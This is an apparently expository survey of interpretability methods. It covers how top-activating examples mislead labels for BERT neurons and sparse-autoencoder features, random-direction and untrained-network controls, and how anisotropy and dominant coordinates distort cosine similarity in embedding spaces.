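*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a later paper on sparse autoencoders, notes that interpretations of their features rest entirely on how strongly the features activate on large samples of text. Outlying texts in the sample could therefore distort these interpretations too.

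van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much descriptions of features depend on the examples behind them. One language model described each feature from a random draw of texts that activate it, and another scored how well the description predicted the feature's activations on other text. They then drew the examples again from the same corpus. On three of the four scores, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would produce, or less. They didn't count outlying sentences, so the cause could be something else, but a feature's score clearly depended on which examples happened to be in the sample.

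*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests more stability. With a different corpus, many features of a sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B became less active, but those that remained active were about as easy to interpret as before. This result concerns how well people or models can describe features, so it doesn't establish that a feature would get the same description from both corpora.

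Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether outlying sentences explain why a neuron's apparent concept changes from one corpus to another. They removed the most distant 1 per cent of sentences in one test and the most distant 10 per cent in another, but the misleading patterns persisted both times. Outlying sentences therefore explain why the same texts recur in the lists of top activations, but most of the false concepts that people saw in the annotation experiment must have another source.

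### Checks on a set of top-activation lists

Counting the different sentences in the lists is an easy way to check for repeats. If a corpus has N sentences and the lists have m places in total, choosing sentences at random would give about N(1 − e^(−m/N)) different ones. A much lower count means that some sentences recur more often than chance would explain, and counting each sentence's appearances shows which ones. Exact and near copies need to be merged first, since fifty copies of one advertisement would otherwise count as fifty different sentences.

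A low count doesn't prove that distance is responsible, because related neurons can also share sentences for good reasons. One test is to calculate what share of the places goes to the 1 per cent of sentences farthest from the centre. Another is to make the same lists for a few hundred random directions. If a sentence ranks high along many of those too, its presence in a neuron's list is poor evidence about that neuron. A third test is to read the lowest activations, where very distant sentences should appear about as often as they do among the highest.

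Repeating the analysis without the outermost 1 per cent of sentences, and then without the outermost 10 per cent, shows whether a neuron's label depends on them. If the neuron's top sentences change from formulas to questions about travel, the first label described a few unusual sentences. If the label still fits, it doesn't depend on the sentences removed, although it may hold only for that corpus. Removing the outermost sentences may also discard the only real examples of a rare concept, such as mathematical notation in a collection of everyday questions.

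Researchers can also check where the top sentences come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counted the source datasets behind each neuron's top prompts and found that every set came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts. A label that fits examples from several sources is less likely to describe a quirk of one of them. The count can still give false reassurance if the same few outlying texts from each source appear in every list, so it works best alongside a count of the different sentences across the lists.

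## Groups of similar sentences mistaken for a neuron's concept

A neuron's top-activating sentences can share an obvious theme that the neuron doesn't represent. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent one concept in one corpus and an unrelated concept in another. The main proposed explanation is that the sentences at the far end of a direction often come from one group of similar sentences, and each corpus has different groups at its edges. Outlying sentences can't be the main cause of the false themes, which persist without them.

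### Three readings of neuron 221

The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that activate it most are about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The Wikipedia sentences that activate it most, taken from a question-answering dataset, begin with a date and report an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a recording contract in 2010. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, a character takes something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list suggests a label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

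To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues embedded 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 passages from the question-answering dataset (QNLI), 203,736 passages from Wikipedia as a whole and 198,085 sentences from novels. Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. A set could be the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or a random draw from a corpus. The annotators knew the corpus but not the type of set. A pattern was any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Two annotators read each set:

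| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The samples are small, but the gap between top-activating and random sentences is too large to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 60 to 90 per cent for neurons, 65 to 90 for random directions and 5 to 30 for random sentences. Patterns in the top-activating sets also covered more of the ten sentences, on average 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in the random sets.

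The top sentences for a random direction showed a pattern about as often as those for a neuron, even though a random direction has no special role in the network. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron itself encodes a concept.

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. This average is probably based on far fewer than 25 neurons. The 25 neuron sets are split 5, 8, 6 and 6 among the corpora, so annotators can't have read 25 different neurons in every corpus.

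When both annotators found a pattern in a set, they also did not necessarily find the same one. In the random sets, annotators found a pattern in 19 of 58 readings, or 33 per cent. If two people each saw a pattern in a third of such sets, independently of each other, both would see one in about three of the 29 sets by chance, close to the observed four. The annotators also varied widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set. A researcher who reads a list alone should expect to see a theme in many lists that have none.

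### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an embedding space can hold a concept.

A local concept exists only as a cluster in the embedding space. For example, all the sentences about chess might lie in one small region, with no direction along which chess becomes steadily more common. If a direction happens to point towards that cluster and no other sentences lie further along it, the chess sentences will still rank highest.

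A dataset-level concept appears more often in sentences further along a direction, but only within the region that one corpus occupies. For example, sentences further along a direction might be about desserts more often in a collection of recipes, while the same direction might instead order sentences by length in a collection of court judgments.

A global concept becomes more common in sentences as one moves along a particular direction in the embedding space, from any starting point. If the past tense is a global concept, sentences further along its direction are more often in the past tense, whether they come from recipes, court judgments or novels.

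All three kinds of concept can produce the same top ten sentences in a single corpus, so the list alone can't show which kind it reflects. The opposite error is also possible, because a direction may combine ten global concepts, and a reader will see no pattern if its top ten contains one sentence for each. Most sentences also involve several concepts, so the most noticeable thing the top sentences share may not be what raised their activations.

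### Why the top sentences share a theme

The first of the three premises behind the explanation from clusters is that the corpora occupy different regions of the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that identified a sentence's corpus from its embedding with high accuracy, and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed the corpora as distinct clusters. These results support the premise but don't establish what separates the corpora. A classifier could distinguish Quora from Wikipedia just by whether a sentence is phrased as a question. Questions and statements about music could still score equally along a "music" direction, in which case the highest-scoring sentences from both corpora would be about music.

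The second premise is that neighbouring sentences resemble each other. BERT's embeddings formed coherent groups in the map at both large and small scales, although similarities between its CLS vectors match human similarity ratings poorly.

According to the third premise, the sentences at the far end of a direction are neighbours. This isn't true in every space. Suppose the embeddings spread evenly over n directions with variance 1 in each, and two sentences both have activation t along one of these directions, measured from the centre. They share the component t, but their other n − 1 components are unrelated, so the cosine between their deviations from the centre is about

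t² / (t² + n − 1)

For t = 4, roughly the value a sentence needs to reach a Quora top ten, this cosine is 0.02 if n is 768. The top ten would then have almost nothing in common except their activation. If n is 22, the effective dimension of gte-Qwen2 with clustering prompts, the cosine is 0.43. Tight clusters can also make the top sentences similar, whatever the number of dimensions. For example, fifty questions about song lyrics can fill the top ten if they form a cluster far out along a direction.

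When all three premises hold, the sentences that most activate a neuron form a different cluster in each corpus, and each cluster has its own theme. This also explains why random directions do as well as neurons, since some group of sentences lies farthest along any direction.

Merging the corpora doesn't solve the problem. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, every top-ten sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top-ten sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one corpus. An analyst has to make a separate list for each corpus to see whether the theme changes.

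### The locality score

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the third premise with a locality score. For each top-activating sentence, they calculated its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the full space and put them in a histogram. A second histogram held the dot products between top-activating sentences. If h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of the two histograms in bin i, the score is

L = Σᵢ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σᵢ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

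The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If the top sentences all come from one neighbourhood, they should be about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours, so the score should be high.

Directions with a pattern had a mean score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). Their mean was higher in all four corpora, but the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level only for Quora and the novels.

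Both means are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1. This may be partly because a histogram of about ten values in narrow bins overlaps little even with that of another sample from the same distribution. Without knowing how two such samples would score, it's hard to say whether 0.026 is high or low. The result supports the claim that closeness contributes to the patterns, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local geometry.

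The paper also doesn't make clear which directions count as having no pattern. It gives a mean score of 0.016 for Wikipedia directions without a pattern, but both annotators found a pattern in all eleven Wikipedia sets from neurons and random directions.

Choosing neighbours by dot product favours long vectors. But most BERT vectors have similar lengths, so this probably affects the order of close candidates more than the overall result.

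A high score also can't show that a concept is local, because sentences at the end of a global direction could be close together too. But if a neuron's theme changes between corpora, the theme can't be a global concept.

### Words that change steadily along a neuron

To search for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided the whole corpus into fifths and counted how often each token occurred in each fifth. They called a token monotonic for that neuron if its count rose every time or fell every time from one fifth to the next. They did this for 768 neurons and the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, about 703,000 neuron-token pairs.

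In each corpus, between 22.7 and 29.6 per cent of the pairs were monotonic, and 1.9 per cent were monotonic in all four. Five counts in random order rise or fall steadily in a single corpus with probability 2/5!, or 1.7 per cent. The chance figure to compare with the 1.9 per cent is the probability that this happens in all four corpora, which is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million, if the orders are independent.

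That comparison is too easy to pass, however, because it ignores how common steady trends are within each corpus. A better one multiplies the observed rates, which shows how often the trends would coincide if they were unrelated between corpora:

| Number of corpora | Observed | Random order | Unrelated trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | 1.7% | – |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 0.03% | 6.1–8.2% |
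| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 0.0005% | 1.7–2.2% |
| Four | 1.9% | 0.000008% | 0.5% |

The observed share of pairs that are monotonic in all four corpora is almost four times what unrelated trends would give. Some of the excess could arise because certain tokens or neurons produce steady trends more easily than others. The direction of the trends is stronger evidence that the corpora share them. If direction were unrelated between corpora, only one in eight of these pairs would change in the same direction in all four, but about five in six do (0.8 per cent of all pairs rise in every corpus and 0.8 per cent fall in every corpus). BERT's space therefore has some global directions, although most steady trends in one corpus don't carry over to the others.

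These trends can be slight because each fifth of a corpus holds between 12,000 and 41,000 sentences, enough for a small but consistent difference to be detectable. The tokens that most often show such trends are mainly grammatical. "Can" becomes steadily more or less frequent along 120 neurons, "is" along 99 and "she" along 70. A reader of ten extreme sentences is unlikely to notice that "can" is a little more common among them than elsewhere.

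In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) also found that form matters more than meaning. They examined 6,507 sentences along the principal components of a transformed version of BERT's CLS vector. Sentences with the highest values on the first component were short phrases without verbs, and those with the lowest were mostly long and contained rare words. On the second component, the sentences with the lowest values were all short conversational replies, while those with the highest formed no coherent group. The two ends of a direction can thus have different properties, and Nikolaev and Padó suggest that the middle may contain still other kinds of sentences.

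### Newer models and several corpora

The annotation experiment used only BERT, an encoder from 2018, without further training. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the false patterns occur there too. Contrastive training could make the sentences at the end of a direction even more alike, but the BERT results can't show how large the effect is in newer models.

The most direct remedy is to repeat the analysis on several corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Van der Ben and colleagues did something similar when they scored descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. They drew new examples from the same corpus and also compared four corpora: the Pile, C4 (another general web collection), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. For the small model Pythia-160M, stable differences between features accounted for only 3 to 15 per cent of the variance in scores across corpora, depending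 on the scoring method.

The average over features did not show this instability. For the same model, the mean score on a test of recognising activating texts stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 in all four corpora. A feature may score well on the Pile and badly on computer code because it represents something that code lacks. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections, and with one scoring method the ten best features on each still overlapped less than chance would predict.

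The descriptions stayed similar when the scores changed, as measured by the cosine between their embeddings. This could mean that the features have stable meanings and only the scores are noisy. However, some embedding models give even unrelated sentences high cosines, so a high cosine between two descriptions is weak evidence that they share a meaning unless it exceeds the typical cosine between descriptions of different features.

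*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that some neurons are less likely to be mislabeled because they have an identifiable effect on the output. It studies neurons that promote a particular next token, so a label can refer to that token, and the top prompts are only part of the evidence.

### Random directions and untrained networks

If random directions give equally convincing lists, a convincing list isn't evidence of a learned concept. Two later studies applied the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers had proposed as better units than neurons.

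In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. A language model described each feature based on up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. A second model then used the description to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts activated it, at varying strengths, and the other half were random texts that didn't.

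Fully trained features had a mean accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.88 when every decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The constrained features could still differ considerably from random ones, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 per cent of its squared length in new directions, and the encoder vectors did not have this constraint.

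Fixing the encoder vectors at random values makes each feature's activation depend on a random direction, which is closer to the BERT experiment. About 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Learned features therefore did clearly better than random directions, unlike the neurons in BERT. But an autoencoder of this kind has 73,728 features, so 30 per cent is about 22,000 random directions with descriptions that seem to work.

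Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the whole language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did this for the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One of the random versions kept the trained token embeddings. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were then tested by using them to predict which tokens activated those features.

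In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In small models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear difference. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because even an untrained network gives every occurrence of "dog" the same starting vector. A feature can therefore be active on "dog" and almost nothing else, which makes the description "the word dog" correct even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Features from random networks did tend to activate on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent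 more abstract concepts.

Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, which count a simple feature for one word as much as an abstract one. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing beyond what is in a random network. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is most informative when researchers also check whether the trained model's features depend on more than the presence of particular words.

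### Examples from the whole range of activations

Top-activating examples are still the usual starting point. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents *SAEfarer*, a tool for examining the features of text classifiers. The tool shows the highest-activating texts by default, alongside a chart of the classifier's predictions at every level of activation. Some of the five doctoral students who tried it found features whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own text. One reason is that the tool shows only short extracts, and a token's activation can depend on words outside the extract.

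Looking only at the images with the highest activations can miss part of what a network has learned. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. Squares were often on the left in the training images, so position was a partly reliable clue. The six images with the highest activations for "square" were all large squares and didn't show that the network used position. But among six images from the middle of the range, three weren't squares but were on the left, which showed that the network had learned to use position as well as shape. Six images only illustrate the effect, but the experimenters knew the bias was there because they had built it into the training images.

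Recent methods for describing autoencoder features sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and takes five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and tests the descriptions on separate articles. It includes some deliberately difficult test texts, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder vector is active. An overly broad description can pass a test against random texts but fail on these.

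*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) has a model write texts for a given direction and uses 64 of them per feature as examples. This avoids relying on a search corpus, but the texts also reflect the tendencies of the model that writes them.

Korznikov and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.90 on a test that included texts of varying activation strength, which is encouraging evidence that descriptions based on top examples also hold at lower activations. But the average can be high even if descriptions often fail on weakly activating texts. A description would also have an accuracy of 0.90 if it rejected every inactive text and recognised all of the stronger half of the active texts but only 60 per cent of the weaker half.

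*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divided activations into ten levels and found that features were easier to interpret at high levels than at low ones. One of its tests used an embedding model to tell activating examples from others. The score is the probability that the model ranks an activating example above a non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. Scores were between 0.64 and 0.70 for the highest level and close to chance for most others. They probably understate how interpretable the lower levels are, because the embedding model compared whole passages and gave little weight to the marked token on which the feature was active. Its scores also correlated less with human judgements (0.48) than a language model's did (0.84).

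Some features do not activate on new text that fits their labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated texts to match each feature's examples and measured how many activated it. Eight features with description scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, meaning none of the generated texts activated them. Three of the eight may have failed to activate because the relevant words came at the very start of the text.

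*SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature whose published description was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that description didn't activate it. The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fitted the examples, much as "song titles" fitted neuron 221's list from Quora. Writing new sentences that fit a label but differ from the examples in every other way is a quick test for this kind of error.

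### Features of the data and features of the model

Even a label that holds in several corpora and at every level of activation may describe the data rather than the model's computation. Activations are a function of the input, so they retain patterns in the input whether or not the model uses them. Interpretability researchers have debated this objection since 2025.

Suppose nearly all questions about songs in a corpus contain quotation marks, and the model's later layers use only the quotation marks. These questions will then score high along the quotation-mark direction. An analyst who looks only at the activations can't tell whether the model computes "song", "quotation marks" or both. Dataset-level concepts have the same problem, since they depend on which sentences happen to occur together.

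Sparse autoencoders can also divide the information differently from the model. Suppose a corpus has sentences in French and English about cooking and law, and that later layers use language and subject separately. An autoencoder can reconstruct the embeddings with two active features per sentence, one for language and one for subject. It can also use a single feature per sentence, such as "French cooking", and training for sparsity favours this. Both solutions describe the activations equally well, so the activations alone don't show which one matches the model.

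Korznikov and colleagues tested a related problem on artificial activations, which were 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on these vectors. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Directions may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right.

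One reply is that activations are still a good place to start, since a layer's activations contain whatever the later layers use from it. Another is that a description in human terms can be useful even if the model divides the information differently. For example, a monitoring system may only need a "French cooking" feature to show reliably that a text is French and about food. Neither reply helps a researcher who wants to know how the model reaches its output.

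A third reply is to change the activation along a direction and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. This can expose features that the model doesn't use, but success is weaker evidence for the label than it seems, because a direction that is merely similar to one the model uses will also affect the output. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, an edit had to change the country the model associated with a city without changing the associated language. Autoencoders scored 0.72 when fully trained, 0.73 when their decoder vectors were held near random values, and about 0.6 when those vectors were completely random. The test chooses a combination of features for each edit, so many imprecise directions together can have the same effect as one accurate direction.

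Methods that use more of the network try to address this problem by choosing features according to their effects on later layers. These methods can still pick up regularities that the network doesn't use if a layer merely passes them on. A more demanding test of a single labelled direction is to intervene along it and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length, on sentences from a corpus that was not used to choose the label.

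## Dominant directions and what they do to cosine similarity

Cosine similarity works best when embeddings spread over many directions. If nearly all point the same way, or differ mainly along one direction, unrelated sentences can have cosines close to 1. Researchers call such spaces anisotropic, but the word covers three arrangements: a large shared mean, a few directions that hold most of the variance, and separate clusters that are each evenly spread.

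### Three kinds of uneven spread

Isotropy, or even spread, has two exact definitions in the literature. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) defines vectors as isotropic if every direction from the origin is equally likely, so that random pairs have a mean cosine of 0. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the covariance matrix to be a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the variance around the centre is the same in every direction. Shifting every vector by the same amount changes their directions from the origin but not their covariance, so a set of vectors can meet one definition and fail the other.

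A large shared mean is the simplest case. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Adding (11, 0) and (9, 0) to the original pair gives four vectors spread evenly around the same mean, with a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate, but every cosine between them is still at least 0.98.

A dominant coordinate can have the same effect without any shared mean. The vectors (12, 1), (4, −1), (−4, −1) and (−12, 1) have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. Their variance is 80 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The cosine is 0.95 for pairs whose first coordinates have the same sign and −0.88 or lower for all other pairs, so the second coordinate has little effect on cosine similarity.

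To illustrate separate clusters, we can add mirror images around (−10, 0) to the four vectors around (10, 0). Each cluster has equal variance in both coordinates, but the eight vectors together have a variance of 100.5 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting the overall mean changes nothing because that mean is zero, but subtracting each cluster's own mean makes the variances equal again.

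Three common measures give these sets very different ratings:

| Set of vectors | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the top component | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shared mean | 0.995 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Dominant coordinate | 0.01 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Two even clusters | 0.00 | 99.5% | 0.01 |

The mean cosines include each vector's cosine with itself, which matters only in sets this small. IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By mean cosine, the set with a shared mean is extremely uneven and the other two are even, while IsoScore gives the opposite result. None of the three measures distinguishes a dominant coordinate from a pair of clusters.

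Real models show the same disagreement. Parupudi measured a mean cosine between random pairs of 0.696 in the embedding model E5-large and 0.572 in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, so E5-large looks less even by this measure. Qwen2.5-7B looks less even by two other measures. Its largest coordinate holds 15 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.2 per cent in E5-large, and its IsoScore is 0.002, compared with 0.118.

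### Why a high mean cosine can be harmless

Suppose every embedding has the same large value M in one coordinate, and let r and s be the remaining coordinates of two embeddings. Then

cos ≈ 1 − ‖r − s‖² / (2M²)

For (10, 1) and (10, −1), this gives 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. All the cosines are close to 1, but they still rank pairs by the distance between their other coordinates. For vectors of length one, cosine ranks pairs exactly as distance does, and subtracting the centre from both vectors doesn't change the distance between them.

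When embeddings share a large mean, a fixed cosine similarity threshold, such as 0.8, is unreliable for judging whether a pair is similar, but the ranking of pairs can stay nearly the same. A coordinate with most of the variance is a bigger problem because it determines which pairs rank highest.

### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh compared 1,000 randomly chosen words, each in a sentence, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The mean cosine similarity between words was near 0 only in ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and recommended subtracting the mean cosine of random words before interpreting any other similarity. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average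 pair of random words.

Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few coordinates produce most of this effect. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, and coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

For (10, 1) and (10, −1), the contributions are 0.99 and −0.01. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged them over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new cosines could explain:

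| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Explained without the top one | Explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In GPT-2, one coordinate contributes three quarters of the mean cosine similarity, but removing it leaves the differences between pairs mostly unchanged. This is because it largely adds a similar amount to every pair's similarity, while two other coordinates account for much of the variation. In BERT and XLNet, a single coordinate both raises the mean and determines which pairs look similar. In GloVe and Word2Vec, no coordinate contributes much more than a tenth of the mean.

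Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates with the most influence on cosine similarity were generally not those with the most influence on the models' predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The coordinates that dominated cosine correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

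Averaging token vectors into a sentence embedding doesn't stop a few coordinates from dominating cosine similarity. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, found a mean cosine of 0.99 between random sentences in the output layer of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and one coordinate contributed 0.89 of it. In a sentence embedding model derived from XLM-R, the mean was 0.27 and no coordinate contributed more than about 0.01. Multilingual BERT had a mean of 0.61, but its largest contribution was only 0.03, so a high mean cosine doesn't always come from outlier dimensions. Contributions were larger in layer 8 of the same model, where two coordinates contributed 0.39 and 0.16 to a mean of 0.73.

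Hämmerl and colleagues also found large differences between languages. In the sentence embedding model, random pairs of English sentences had a mean cosine of 0.17, while random pairs of Swahili sentences had a mean of 0.59. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore be high for two English sentences but below average for two Swahili ones.

Rudman and colleagues questioned the cone for another reason. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT all had IsoScores below 0.18, but a low IsoScore is equally compatible with a long, thin cloud centred on the origin, which isn't a cone. IsoScores also did not fall significantly in later layers, unlike the pattern Ethayarajh found with mean cosine. Rudman and colleagues also found lower mean cosines than earlier studies, which they attributed to sampling noise because those studies used as few as 1,000 pairs. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a large difference, since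 the mean of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in texts or model versions are a more plausible cause.

### Clusters that are even inside

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) also revised the cone finding in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the spaces of contextual language models and argued that the space is isotropic within them. On this account, the whole space looks uneven because the clusters lie in different places.

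*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) tests this by dividing word vectors into up to 20 groups with k-means and subtracting each group's mean. Its measure sums exp(u·w) over all the word vectors w for each of a set of directions u taken from the data, then divides the smallest sum by the largest. A value near 1 indicates even spread. BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.01 after ordinary centring and to 0.26 with 20 groups. RoBERTa's rose from 0.000003 to 0.015 and then to 0.60. GPT-2's stayed below 10⁻⁴⁰ throughout, which contradicts the finding of Cai and colleagues for that model. Even after centring by group, GPT-2's vectors lay close to a line through the origin, an arrangement in which random pairs can have a mean cosine near 0.

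The higher scores for BERT and RoBERTa don't prove that their spaces contain natural clusters. Cutting a long, thin cloud with no clusters into 20 equal pieces along its length still reduces the variance in that direction 400-fold within each piece. The score also depends on scale. When all the vectors are short, every exponential is close to 1 and so is the score, whatever the shape of the cloud. Subtracting group means shortens the vectors, which can raise the score by itself.

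Training a model to separate groups usually makes its vectors spread less evenly across directions. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) optimised sentence and word vectors for four classification tasks over 1,000 updates. They tracked IsoScore, which measures this evenness, and the silhouette score, which is high when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. The silhouette score rose as IsoScore fell, with correlations from −0.81 to −0.98. The experiment measured the vectors during training and did not test new sentences.

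Well-defined clusters and isotropy can coexist, although Mickus and Attieh also give a mathematical argument that they can't. For example, four equally large, tight clusters at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10) are clearly separate, and the variance is the same in both coordinates. The mistake in the argument is that it leaves out the lengths of the vectors when simplifying IsoScore.

Tight clustering conflicts with isotropy when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions. The centres of k clusters vary along at most k − 1 directions, so if the clusters are very tight, the participation ratio can't be much above k − 1. Twenty such clusters in 768 dimensions would have an IsoScore of at most about 0.02. A low score can therefore come from the clusters an analyst hopes to find, and whitening may make them harder to see because it equalises the variances.

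### Nineteen measures on nineteen encoders

Parupudi's study of nineteen encoders is the broadest test of how much uneven spread harms comparisons between sentences. The encoders range from small sentence embedding models to language models with seven billion parameters. The study covers nineteen similarity measures and seven datasets: three with graded similarity ratings, two that mark paraphrases, and two that mark whether one sentence implies another. For every combination of encoder, measure and dataset, Parupudi calculated the rank correlation between the measure's scores and the labels.

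The study calls an encoder crowded if one coordinate holds more than 1 per cent of the variance, and well spread otherwise. Cosine had a mean correlation of 0.602 on the ten well-spread encoders, and the best alternative beat it by only 0.001. On the nine crowded encoders, cosine's mean was 0.324, and the best alternative beat it by 0.055, about a fifth of the gap between the groups. Geometry may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ in training.

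The measures with the largest gains limit the influence of any single coordinate. The best measure replaces the values in each vector with their ranks and correlates the ranks, and it gained 0.053 on average. A coordinate with a value of 200 then counts only as the largest of 768 values. Canberra distance, which scales each coordinate's difference by the size of the values, gained 0.051, and Manhattan distance gained 0.028. Chebyshev distance, which uses only the largest difference in any coordinate, lost 0.115.

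Across all nineteen encoders, the variance share of the largest coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain over cosine. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The linear correlation was almost as high for the share in the first principal component (0.94), but lower for mean cosine (0.69) and IsoScore (about 0.55). The weaker result for mean cosine fits the calculation with the constant M, since mean cosine also counts a shared constant that barely affects rankings. The rank correlations of the broader measures were closer to that of the largest coordinate's share, so the study doesn't establish that share as the single correct measure.

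Parupudi also tested whether model size or differences in vector length explain the gain, and neither does. The best alternative gained 0.067 on Qwen2.5-7B but 0.004 on SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is about the same size. Scaling every vector to length one left the average gain almost unchanged. The crowded encoders gained on all seven datasets, from 0.030 on one paraphrase set to 0.087 on a set of similarity ratings.

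### Why removing the top directions isn't a clean causal proof

If dominant directions cause the problem, removing them should improve cosine's results and reduce the advantage of the other measures. Parupudi projected the top principal directions out of each embedding and repeated the comparison. On the crowded encoders, removing one direction cut the best alternative's advantage by 38 per cent, removing five by 76 per cent, and removing ten by 87 per cent. Cosine's mean correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10 per cent. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions contained useful information.

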